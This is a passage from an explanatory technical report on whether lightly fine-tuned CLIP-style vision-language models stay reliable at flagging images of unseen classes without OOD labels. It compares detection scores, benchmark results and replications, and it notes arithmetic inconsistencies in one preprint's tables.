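# Reliability of fine-tuned vision-language models on unseen classes without out-of-distribution labels

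## What the question asks and why earlier tests did not answer it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), published by OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Given a photograph and a list of class names, it picks the name that fits best, so it can classify images using any list of names. When it is not accurate enough, people usually fine-tune it by training it further on a few labelled images of each class on the list. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), for example, applies fine-tuning to signals from optical-fibre sensors.

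Classifiers in real use receive images that belong to none of their classes. A model that sorts pet photographs by breed, for example, will eventually get a photograph of a fox. The safe response is to flag the image instead of naming a breed. Researchers call finding such images out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver to an unidentified obstacle instead of mistaking it for an ordinary object.

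The question is whether a fine-tuned CLIP-style model is still reliable on unseen classes when it has neither their names nor any examples of them. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, called it unclear "whether the model is reliable to semantic shifts without OOD labels". Most of the words in that phrase need a definition, and several studies that seem to answer the question used different definitions.

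### From class names to a classifier

CLIP consists of two encoders, networks that turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encoder takes images and the other takes text. Both produce vectors of the same length, 512 numbers in CLIP-B/16, the version that many fine-tuning studies use. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image in the batch with every text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the pairs that belong together and lowers it for all the others. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles.)

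Classification reuses this machinery:

1. Put each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a beagle", and run the sentence through the text encoder. This gives one vector per class.
2. Run the image through the image encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image vector and the vector of each class $k$.
4. Divide the similarities by a number $\tau$, the temperature, and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

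$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of names on the list. This procedure involves no training on the task, so the result is called zero-shot CLIP in the literature. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

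Step 4 causes the problem for detection. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the names on the list, which has no entry for "none of these". The formula also ignores the overall level of the similarities, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. An image that matches every name badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches every name well. Ming and Li illustrate the problem with a bird and a list of four names: headphone, cat, flamingo and butterfly. The model has to assign the bird to one of them. If its similarities to the names were 0.20, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.22 (invented numbers), the softmax at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01 would give flamingo a probability of 83%.

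### What each kind of fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning methods differ in which of these parts they alter, and this matters for unseen classes more than the methods' names suggest.

CoOp (Context Optimization), introduced in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), replaces the words "a photo of a" in the template with a few trainable vectors that need not correspond to real words. The text encoder receives these context vectors followed by the class name, and classification proceeds as before. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The error signal passes back through the text encoder but changes only the context vectors, so both encoders stay fixed. In the standard version, all classes share the same context. Ming and Li use four context vectors, so training adjusts 4 ×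 512 = 2,048 numbers. This changes the class vectors, but each image's vector stays the same as in zero-shot CLIP.

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) makes the template depend on the image. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) added a small two-layer network, the Meta-Net, which computes one extra vector from the image vector. CoCoOp adds this extra vector to every context vector, so each image gets its own slightly different set of class vectors. The Meta-Net also produces a vector for the fox, but it was trained only on known classes, and that training does little to determine what the fox's vector should be.

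Tip-Adapter leaves the text side alone and adds a memory of examples. In *Tip-Adapter* (2022) the memory holds the image vectors of the few labelled images (the keys) together with their labels (the values). A new image gets a cosine similarity $s_{k,d}$ to each stored image $d$ of class $k$. In Ming and Li's notation, the method converts each of these to $e^{-\beta(1-s_{k,d})}$, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls off faster the larger $\beta$ is. It then averages them over the class to get $\tilde{s}_k$ and adds the result to the text similarity:

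$$\text{final similarity for class } k = \alpha\,\tilde{s}_k + s_k$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the examples count. None of this involves training. Tip-Adapter-F trains the keys but keeps the stored labels fixed. With 100 classes and 16 images of each, the keys contain 819,200 trainable numbers, four hundred times as many as in CoOp. Both methods still count as light fine-tuning, which means training a small set of added parameters while the encoders stay fixed. The fibre-sensor paper uses Tip-Adapter-F with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 3.

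A linear probe also keeps the image encoder fixed but drops the text encoder. It trains a new weight vector for each class directly on the image vectors. It doesn't use the class names, so its outputs are no longer similarities between images and text. Radford and colleagues found that a probe on CLIP's own features needs, on average, four labelled images per class to match zero-shot CLIP.

Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights. The standard recipe, as Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe it in *CLIPood*, adds a new linear classifier to the image encoder and trains both together. They object that this breaks the connection between images and text, and prefer to keep the class-name vectors as the classifier, freeze the text encoder and train only the image encoder. Both methods change the image vectors, even for classes that no training image shows, and this can do harm or good.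 CoOp leaves the image vectors unchanged.

In their ordinary form, these methods learn only from images of known classes, and the loss rewards a high probability for the correct name among the known names. It does not reward a low similarity between an image of a fox and the name "beagle", so if fine-tuning improves the detection of foxes, it does so as a side effect.

### Which shift, and unseen by whose standard

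*△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways in which test images can differ from training images. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, as when the pet classifier gets a pencil sketch of a beagle. It should accept the sketch and name the breed. Under semantic shift, the images show new classes, as when the classifier gets an ordinary photograph of a fox, which it should flag. According to Zhu and colleagues, the problem of handling both shifts at once is largely underexplored.

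"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) can refer to familiar classes in a new style, such as sketches, or to classes absent from fine-tuning, which is called semantic shift. Better OOD performance may therefore mean only that a model names sketches more accurately. Shu and colleagues, who use "out-of-distributions" in their subtitle, study both kinds, which they call domain shift and open class, but in both they measure whether the model gives the correct name. This report is about semantic shift, and success means flagging images from unseen classes.

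"Unseen" also needs a definition, because CLIP's training data almost certainly included foxes. Radford and colleagues collected the images with 500,000 search queries, and the base list included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, therefore define known and unseen classes by the label list of the task at hand, regardless of what the pre-training data contained. Under this definition, which Ming and Li keep, a fox is unseen for the pet classifier because "fox" is not on its label list.

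The definition makes the problem easier than it sounds in one respect. The image encoder may well place foxes in a sensible region of its own, apart from dogs. But the classifier compares the image vector only with the names it has, and a detector without OOD labels has to work out from those comparisons alone that no name fits. (OOD labels here means any information about the unseen classes, whether their names or images marked as belonging to them.)

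### Three scores computed from the same similarities

A detector computes a number for each image, the score, and flags the image if the score falls below a threshold. Three scores recur throughout the literature on fine-tuned CLIP, and all of them start from the similarities $s_k$. Maximum similarity (MS) is just the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{MS}} = \max_k s_k$$

The other two apply the softmax first and take the largest probability:

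$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ at CLIP's default of 0.01, this score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the model's ordinary confidence in its answer. At a much higher temperature, it is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced with $\tau$ = 1. The two scores can rank images quite differently, even though they share a formula. The similarities below are invented and use the four-name list again.

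| Image | Similarity to headphone, cat, flamingo, butterfly | MS | MSP | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (known) | 0.20, 0.21, 0.30, 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.9995 | 0.267 |
| Sparrow (unseen) | 0.20, 0.21, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.256 |
| Cluttered shop window (unseen) | 0.27, 0.27, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.252 |

By MS the shop window comes close to the flamingo, because it resembles everything a little. MCM puts it last. The MCM values look hopelessly squeezed together, but detection depends only on their order and on where the threshold lies. When the similarities differ by much less than $\tau$, as they do here, MCM is very nearly

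$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all the names. So MCM at temperature 1 measures how far the best match stands above the average match.

MSP mostly measures how far the best-matching class leads the runner-up. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.01 in similarity makes the top class about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. A photograph of a beagle might have a similarity of 0.300 to "beagle" and 0.298 to the name of a similar breed. Its MSP then cannot exceed 55%, well below the sparrow's 83%, although the beagle is a known class and matches its name better than the sparrow matches any class name. MSP is therefore likely to work poorly where the known classes resemble each other.

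Ming and Li give the default temperature for CLIP-B/16 as 100, but that number is a multiplier, whereas $\tau$ in the formula above is a divisor. Setting $\tau$ = 100 would make the softmax a hundred times flatter than MCM's instead of a hundred times sharper. Radford and colleagues' code multiplies the similarities by a learned number, which starts at 1/0.07 (about 14) and is capped at 100. CLIP reached that maximum. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives its learned temperature as 0.01, which is equivalent to a multiplier of 100. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports learned multipliers from 57 to 92 for models of the same design trained on smaller datasets, so the default temperature, and therefore MSP, depends on the particular model.

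Ming, Cai and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that a softmax at a moderate temperature would help. They observed that an unseen image is about equally similar to all the known names. They therefore assumed that the second-highest similarity exceeds the average of all but the highest by less than some small amount, and proved that under this assumption, a softmax above a certain temperature lets through no more unseen images than MS does. The proof depends on that assumption, which describes CLIP after contrastive pre-training and before any fine-tuning. They also warn that in classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss, the softmax worsens overconfidence and makes known and unseen images harder to separate. CoOp and the other trained methods above use that loss. Their few thousand trainable parameters may be too few to spoil the pre-trained similarities, or the loss may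 cause the problem regardless of the number of parameters. The theory does not settle which is true, so the effect has to be measured.

### FPR95 and AUROC on thirty images

Two measures summarise how well a score separates images of known classes from images of unseen ones. One is FPR95, the percentage of unseen images that the detector accepts when the score threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. A lower FPR95 is better. If a test has 20 known images and 10 unseen ones, the threshold is set to accept 19 of the known images. If 3 of the unseen images also pass, FPR95 is 30%. A "positive" here is a known image, so a false positive is an unseen image that the detector accepts.

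AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores above a randomly chosen unseen one. The 20 known and 10 unseen images form 200 pairs. Suppose six of the unseen images score below all 20 known ones, a seventh scores below 19 of them, and the three wrongly accepted as known score below 15, 12 and 10. The known image scores higher in 120 + 19 + 15 + 12 + 10 = 176 pairs, so AUROC is 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

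Choosing the FPR95 threshold requires only known images. Neither measure accounts for how rare unseen images are in deployment. If 100 of 10,000 images are unseen and FPR95 is 30%, the detector catches 70 unseen images but also flags 495 known ones, so about seven in eight flags are false alarms.

### What the earlier tests measured

The best-known test of fine-tuned CLIP on new classes comes from the CoCoOp paper. Zhou and colleagues divided the classes in each of 11 datasets into "base" and "new", trained on 16 images of each base class and then measured accuracy on the new ones. On average, zero-shot CLIP classified 74.22% of the new-class images correctly, compared with 71.69% for CoCoOp and 63.22% for CoOp. CoOp had nevertheless raised base-class accuracy from zero-shot CLIP's 69.34% to 82.69%. On a dataset of textures, CoOp's new-class accuracy was 41.18%, compared with 59.90% for zero-shot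 CLIP.

Base-to-new accuracy measures how well a model chooses among new class names that the experimenters supply. Shu and colleagues describe a protocol that tests base and new classes separately, so the model cannot mistake a new class for a base class. CoOp leaves the image vectors unchanged, so its fall in accuracy must come from the text side, where the learned context places the new names' vectors badly. In detection without OOD labels, nobody supplies those names, and their vectors never enter the score. The score depends on how close the fox image lies to the known names, which base-to-new accuracy does not measure. The fall therefore does not show that CoOp makes a model unreliable at detecting unseen classes, since CoOp could be poor at naming new classes and good at flagging them, or the reverse.

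CLIPood has the same limitation in a milder form. In the base-to-new test, it reaches 74.5% on new classes, slightly above zero-shot CLIP, and 83.9% on base classes. Shu and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which one list contains the names of both base and new classes, and the images may also come from an unfamiliar domain. They argue that this is more realistic because nobody knows in advance which kind of class an image belongs to. The model can mistakenly give a new-class image a base name, which restores part of the difficulty of detection, but the correct name is still on the list.

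Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detection with CLIP and found that it improved greatly when they supplied the names of the unseen classes. They used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, as known and the 10 classes of the related set CIFAR-10 as unseen. Given only the known names, CLIP separated the two sets with an AUROC of 69.49%. Then they added the names of the 10 unseen classes, applied the softmax to all 110 names, and used the total probability of the known names as the score. AUROC rose to 94.68%. They also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at about 96%. With photographs of house numbers as the unseen class, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%. They did not fine-tune CLIP in these experiments. Ming, Cai and colleagues objected that in many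 applications one cannot anticipate the unknown classes. They withheld the names in their own test and reached an average AUROC of 91.49% with ImageNet as the known classes, also without fine-tuning.

Earlier work had tested fine-tuned CLIP on new classes only when their names were supplied, and zero-shot CLIP both with and without names. Fine-tuned CLIP without names remained untested until Ming and Li studied it in 2023. The closest earlier test, by Fort and colleagues, used a vision transformer, an image network without a text encoder. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 without any outliers, and its MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 91.89%. This is encouraging for fine-tuning in general, but the model was trained on the full dataset rather than 16 images per class, and it had no link between images and class names that fine-tuning could weaken.

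### Four ways for information about unseen classes to get in

"Without OOD labels" sounds like a simple condition. In practice, information about unseen classes can enter an experiment at four points:

1. **Names at test time.** Fort and colleagues' experiment with CLIP is the clearest case, and the base-to-new tests belong here too.
2. **Outlier images in training.** In another experiment, Fort and colleagues gave the fine-tuned vision transformer one image of each unseen class, and AUROC rose from about 96% to 98.7%.
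3. **Outliers used to choose settings.** For a detector of unknown bacteria, Fort and colleagues trained on 10 classes discovered before 2011. They then used 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 to help select which saved version of the model to keep, and tested on 60 later ones. The later classes played no part in that choice, but the selection still favoured a model that does well on bacteria from outside the list.
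4. **Labels that only the evaluator uses.** To compute FPR95 or AUROC at all, somebody has to know which test images are unseen.

The question rules out the first three and allows the fourth, provided that nobody adjusts the detector after seeing the result. Names and outlier images are easy to spot in a paper's description of its method, but settings tuned on outliers are harder to spot. MCM has a temperature, Tip-Adapter has $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and every trained method has a number of training steps. Images of known classes can guide some of these choices. In the fibre-sensor paper, for example, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the training-free Tip-Adapter were chosen on labelled validation images. But the value that gives the best accuracy on known classes need not give the best detection of unseen ones, so an experimenter who has outlier images may be tempted to tune the settings on them.

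Li and colleagues' survey sorts detection methods along two of these lines, by whether outlier images are available and whether outlier texts are. "Images seen" usually means substitutes made from known-class images, such as patches of background, rather than real examples of the test classes. These substitutes satisfy the condition because they carry no information about which unseen classes will appear. It is less clear whether negative labels do. These are extra words, taken from a dictionary or a language model, that compete with the known class names. They can be chosen without knowing the test classes, but a large enough dictionary will contain the name of a test class such as "fox".

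## The case that light fine-tuning improves reliability

Ming and Li conclude that light fine-tuning makes CLIP better at flagging unseen classes, provided that the detector uses a suitable score. They recommend MCM. If they are right, a team that fine-tunes CLIP to sort pet photographs also gets a model that is better at flagging foxes as an unseen class, without collecting any pictures of foxes.

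The idea is plausible even without experimental results. CoOp changes only the class vectors, so the image encoder keeps whatever it learned about foxes in pre-training. Sixteen labelled photographs of beagles should locate beagles in the embedding space more precisely than the phrase "a photo of a beagle" does, and there is no obvious reason why a class vector that fits beagles better should also fit foxes better.

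### Five datasets and four methods

Ming and Li took their known classes from five datasets. Caltech-101 contains about a hundred different kinds of object, while Food-101, Oxford-Pets and Stanford-Cars each cover one narrow subject (dishes, cat and dog breeds, and car models). ImageNet-1k is the largest, with 1,000 classes. Ming and Li randomly drew 16 training images per class from each dataset and tested on its original test images.

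The unseen images came from four collections that Li and Rui Huang had earlier assembled as a test for ImageNet-1k: iNaturalist (nature photographs), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures (close-ups of surfaces). None of their categories appears among the known classes.

All the main experiments used CLIP-B/16. Ming and Li compared zero-shot CLIP with four ways of adapting it: CoOp, CoCoOp, Tip-Adapter and Tip-Adapter-F. CoOp and CoCoOp, the two prompt-learning methods, started training from the word vectors of "a photo of a", an ordinary zero-shot prompt.

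The table gives the FPR95, in percent, for the four smaller datasets, averaged over the four unseen collections. The first number in each cell is for MS and the second is for MCM.

| Known classes | Zero-shot CLIP | Tip-Adapter | Tip-Adapter-F | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 37.96 / 15.28 | 13.86 / 6.19 | 14.78 / 6.07 | 8.35 / 6.41 | 5.94 / 5.02 |
| Food-101 | 1.24 / 3.03 | 0.74 / 1.59 | 0.81 / 2.40 | 0.36 / 2.71 | 0.49 / 1.91 |
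| Oxford-Pets | 0.07 / 3.02 | 0.04 / 0.24 | 0.04 / 0.90 | 0.11 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.49 |
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.04 |

With MCM, adaptation lowers the error in all 16 comparisons. With MS it does so in 14, and the two exceptions, both on Oxford-Pets, amount to a few hundredths of a point. The largest improvements are on Caltech-101. Zero-shot CLIP with MCM accepts 15.28% of the unseen images there, and CoCoOp accepts 5.02%. With MS, the fall is from 37.96% to 5.94%. (With MSP, the model's ordinary confidence, CoOp does worse than zero-shot CLIP on Caltech-101, which is why the claim depends on the score.)

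Improving detection did not require giving up accuracy either. On Stanford-Cars, zero-shot CLIP classified 65.27% of the cars correctly, compared with 78.50% for CoOp and 83.40% for Tip-Adapter-F, and both adapted models also accepted fewer images from unseen classes. But accuracy and detection did not always improve together. On Food-101, CoOp slightly lowered accuracy, from 86.10% to 85.50%, while its detection error with MS fell by more than two thirds. On Caltech-101, CoCoOp was the least accurate of the four adapted models, by a small margin, but the best at detection.

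Ming and Li also tried detection without class names. They trained a linear probe on the image vectors of the same 16 images per Caltech-101 class. Three standard scores applied to the probe's outputs gave an average FPR95 between 14% and 21%. A fourth score, which measures how far an image lies from the typical image vectors of each class, did much worse, at 46.34%. They attributed the probe's weakness to overfitting on so few images. Adapted models that kept the class names reached 5% to 6% with MCM, so CLIP's text encoder seems to matter a good deal.

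### How much of the gain comes from training

On Caltech-101, replacing MS with MCM cuts zero-shot CLIP's error by 22.7 points without any labelled images. CoCoOp then removes another 10.3 points. The fall from 37.96% to 5.94% therefore overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because part of it comes from a weakness of MS that a better score would have removed anyway.

Some of the remaining 10.3 points can be gained without training. Tip-Adapter only stores the labelled images and compares new ones with them, yet it reaches 6.19% with MCM, slightly better than CoOp's 6.41%. So using 16 images per class without training gives nearly nine tenths of CoCoOp's advantage over zero-shot CLIP. This supports the view that light adaptation is safe and useful, but it is weaker support for prompt learning in particular, which Ming and Li single out as the strongest approach.

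On the three narrow datasets, there was almost nothing to gain. A photograph of a forest resembles no car model, so the highest similarity is low and MS separates the two easily. Zero-shot CLIP with MS accepts 1.24% of unseen images on Food-101 and 0.07% on each of the other two. On Food-101 and Oxford-Pets, these figures beat every adapted model that uses MCM. A team that sorted dishes and followed the recommendation to train a prompt and use MCM would end up with a worse detector than the untrained model with the simplest score. (It would have a better one if it trained the prompt and kept MS.)

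The case for a substantial improvement therefore rests on Caltech-101 and ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-1k is much harder. CoOp with MCM accepts 37.74% of the unseen images there as known, 7.44 points fewer than with MS. Ming and Li note that this is slightly better than the 38.17% that Ming, Cai and colleagues measured for CLIP-L/14, a larger model, without fine-tuning. On this benchmark, training 2,048 parameters improved detection about as much as moving to a bigger encoder. The error rate is still high, and it is similar (36.68%) on OpenImage-O, a more varied set of unseen images.

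### A shift of a few degrees

Ming and Li explain the improvement geometrically. They measured the average angle between images and their nearest class vector, for Caltech-101 and for each unseen collection. A smaller angle means a higher MS. Prompt learning reduced the angle for known images and increased it for unseen ones, though only by a few degrees. CoCoOp had the stronger effect on known images.

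A shift of a few degrees can matter a lot because the angles are all large and close together. As an invented example, suppose a flamingo has a similarity of 0.30 to its nearest class name and a sparrow has 0.24. The angles are 72.5° and 76.1°. If training moves the flamingo 2° closer and the sparrow 2° further away, the similarities become 0.33 and 0.21, and the gap between them doubles. With CoOp, the whole shift comes from the class vectors.

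This describes what happened on Caltech-101 but doesn't explain why training should produce it. For an image of class $c$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log p_c = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(s_j - s_c)/\tau}$$

The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so training lowers it by increasing the correct class's lead over the others. At a high temperature, MCM measures the best match's lead over the average, so for known images the loss comes very close to rewarding a higher MCM score. It does not directly reward a higher MS, and it does not push down the scores of unseen images, whichever score the detector uses.

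On this reasoning, gains with MCM should be more dependable than gains with MS, although neither is certain. The angles are also an imperfect guide to the error rates, because they are averages, whereas FPR95 depends on a threshold set by the lowest-scoring known images. Training could reduce the average angle for known images without moving the worst 5%.

### More images and other encoders

If labelled images make the class vectors more precise, more images should help. Ming and Li varied the number of labelled images for CoOp and CoCoOp on Caltech-101 and found that the error with both MS and MCM fell as they added more. They describe MCM as promising even with few images.

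They also trained CoOp on Caltech-101 with other versions of CLIP. With MCM, the average FPR95 was 14.67% for the version built on ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, and 8.54% for the larger ResNet-101. The vision transformers CLIP-B/32 and CLIP-L/14 had averages of 6.17% and 3.50%. Larger models mostly did better, though CLIP-B/32 did slightly better than CLIP-B/16, which divides the image more finely. On ResNet-50, MS did better than MCM, with an average of 12.65%. The comparison has no zero-shot figures, so it shows that CoOp with MCM works on several encoders but not that fine-tuning improved each of them.

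### Two errors in the tables

The preprint contains two inconsistencies that affect how far readers can rely on its secondary results. The first is in the encoder comparison, which lists the same four MS results (13.81, 16.49, 25.23 and 13.00) for CLIP-L/14 and CLIP-B/32 but gives averages of 12.30% and 17.13%, respectively. The four results average 17.13, so they belong to CLIP-B/32.

The individual MS results for CLIP-L/14 seem to be printed one block too high in the table, under MSP. The four results there (7.73, 10.96, 19.18 and 11.33) average 12.30, which matches the average printed for MS, not the 15.85 printed for MSP. The AUROC columns follow the same pattern. The MS average is therefore probably correct, and the individual MSP results are missing. The MCM results add up correctly, and the error does not affect the main claim.

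The second inconsistency matters more. Ming and Li tested two additional scores on Caltech-101. The energy score is a smoothed version of MS that also counts the weaker matches. With it, all four adapted models had a much lower FPR95 than zero-shot CLIP (10% to 18%, compared with 58.61%). KL matching compares an image's whole set of class probabilities with the set that is typical of each known class. The table lists zero-shot CLIP's average FPR95 with KL matching as 14.02%, worse than all four adapted models, but the four results in that row average 8.46% (5.51, 9.48, 7.41 and 11.43).

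| KL matching on Caltech-101 | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Tip-Adapter | 6.74 |
| CoCoOp | 7.91 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, recalculated | 8.46 |
| CoOp | 9.40 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 9.81 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, as printed | 14.02 |

If the individual results are right, CoOp and Tip-Adapter-F are worse than zero-shot CLIP with this score, and the gains of the other two shrink to between half a point and two points. The average could instead be right and one of the individual results wrong, and the AUROC figures don't show which is the case. The average AUROC for zero-shot CLIP should be 97.01%, not the printed 97.31%. With that correction, CoOp is ahead of zero-shot CLIP and Tip-Adapter-F is slightly behind. Ming and Li also name CoCoOp's 7.91% as the best result with KL matching, although Tip-Adapter's is lower.

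With the recalculated figure, zero-shot CLIP would do much better with KL matching than with MCM (8.46% against 15.28%), so changing the score would again provide part of what looks like a benefit of fine-tuning with MCM. The adapted models with MCM, at 5% to 6%, would still be ahead of zero-shot CLIP, but by 2 to 3 points instead of 9 or 10.

### Do other groups find the same?

Several groups have since run CoOp with MCM as a baseline for their own methods. They had no incentive to make CoOp look good, so any improvement it shows in their tables is more convincing. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained CoOp several times on ImageNet-1k with different numbers of images and took the zero-shot result from earlier papers. Lu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FA*, ran both CoOp and the zero-shot model themselves and averaged four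 runs of CoOp. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained on 20 images per class. All three groups used CLIP-B/16 and the same four unseen collections as Ming and Li.

| ImageNet-1k, MCM | Images per class | Zero-shot FPR95 (%) | CoOp FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 1 | 42.82 | 44.86 |
| | 2 | 42.82 | 43.54 |
| | 4 | 42.82 | 39.23 |
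| | 16 | 42.82 | 37.50 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 42.63 | 44.24 |
| | 4 | 42.63 | 40.68 |
| | 16 | 42.63 | 37.89 |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | 37.6 | 36.1 |

(Lu and colleagues print 36.17% as CoOp's average with 4 images, which is the average of another method in the same table. The value above is the mean of their four individual results.)

With 16 images, both 2025 replications come within a quarter of a point of Ming and Li's 37.74%. The improvement of about 5 points over zero-shot CLIP is several times the standard deviation between runs (0.90 and 0.71). Both replications also confirm that more images help. With one image per class, however, CoOp is worse than no fine-tuning, and with two it is no better. Results also vary widely between runs when images are scarce. On iNaturalist, the standard deviation was 9.39 points in Lu and colleagues' runs with one image, and Cai and colleagues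 still found 8.66 with four. Ming and Li's optimism about small training sets, based on Caltech-101, does not hold on ImageNet-1k.

Most of the improvement comes from one collection, Textures. In Lu and colleagues' runs with 16 images, the error on Textures falls from 58.35% to 44.68%, while on the other three collections it falls by 1 to 2.5 points. Textures accounts for about 70% of the total gain in those runs and about the same share in Cai and colleagues' results. It makes up a quarter of the average but supplies only 5,640 of the roughly 35,600 unseen images. Without Textures, CoOp's benefit on ImageNet-1k is about 2 points.

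Liu and colleagues also found a small gain, 1.5 points. Their zero-shot baseline is about 5 points better than the others', perhaps because they balanced the test samples, so their figures are useful mainly for comparison within their own table. Of the three tables, theirs is the most informative about Ming and Li's condition that the score must be suitable. It covers 17 scores, including three variants of the paper's own method. On ImageNet-1k, CoOp lowered the FPR95 for 5 scores, including MCM, left one unchanged and raised it for 11. MaxLogit's FPR95, which is the same as that of MS in their setup, rose from 46.7% to 53.8%. This fits the argument that cross-entropy training supports MCM more directly than MS. Someone who picked a score without knowing this would more likely than not have made the detector worse.

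A second test by the same group is more favourable. They divided the species in a dataset of bird photographs into known and unseen ones, so that many of the unseen birds had close relatives among the known. CoOp improved 16 of the 17 scores, including MaxLogit. With MCM, the error fell from 73.0% to 67.8%. So the benefit extends to unseen classes that resemble the known ones, although a detector that accepts two thirds of the unseen birds is of little practical use. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) compared eight prompt-learning methods on closely related classes from 13 datasets and also found only modest detection, with an average AUROC of about 81% for both CoOp and CoCoOp with MaxLogit.

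For the smaller datasets, only Lu and colleagues come close to replicating Ming and Li's results, and they give no zero-shot figures. Their results for CoOp with MCM are similar to Ming and Li's on Food-101 (2.83%, against 2.71%) and Stanford-Cars (0.08%, against 0.05%). On Caltech-101, however, they found 10.72%, where Ming and Li had 6.41%. Compared with Ming and Li's zero-shot figure of 15.28%, the higher result would cut CoOp's improvement by about half on the dataset that shows it most clearly.

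The evidence on CoCoOp, Ming and Li's best method on Caltech-101, is mixed. *LoCoOp* (2023), which proposes a different way of training prompts, reports an FPR95 of 35.53% for CoCoOp with MCM on ImageNet-1k. *Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions* (2024) reports 39.22% on a subset of ImageNet with only 100 classes, which ought to be an easier task. Its explanation is that the Meta-Net is trained only on known images, so the prompts it produces for unseen images make the model more overconfident. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical. CoCoOp is also slow because it has to compute new class vectors for every image. *LoCoOp* measured about 149 milliseconds per image, compared with under 3 for a fixed prompt.

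### Where the evidence runs out

All these tests use photographs of a kind common in CLIP's pre-training data. On EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images sorted by land use, Lu and colleagues found that CoOp with MCM accepted 95.35% of the images from unseen classes, with an AUROC of 48.25%, slightly worse than guessing. Without a zero-shot figure, we can't tell whether fine-tuning caused the failure or just didn't fix it. Either way, the combination that Ming and Li recommend can fail completely on a specialised task, even with 16 labelled images per class.

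Known classes may also look different in use from how they looked in training. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds, and most became noticeably worse. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that prompt-learning methods designed for detection similarly become significantly worse at recognising an image as known when its class or style was missing from the training images. For example, a detector trained on studio portraits of beagles might flag a beagle in long grass as unknown.

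Ming and Li's conclusion covers only methods that keep both encoders fixed, and they did not study full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes the image vectors themselves, so the argument that CLIP's knowledge of foxes stays intact does not apply to it. Even so, *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations* argues that freezing the weights, or tuning only some of them, can be a poor choice for a new task, and that fine-tuning the multi-modal model can give notable detection performance. If that holds more widely, reliable detection after fine-tuning does not require fixed encoders.

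## The case that ordinary fine-tuning needs protection against unseen classes

Sixteen photographs of beagles also show lawns, sofas and leads, and CoOp's loss does not separate the dog from its surroundings. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai and colleagues argue that prompt learning therefore pulls the class vectors towards the backgrounds of the training images as well as towards the classes. A fox on a lawn would then score too high for "beagle" because of the lawn. On this view, fine-tuning on a few images is still worthwhile, but the loss needs an extra term that keeps the backgrounds out of the class vectors.

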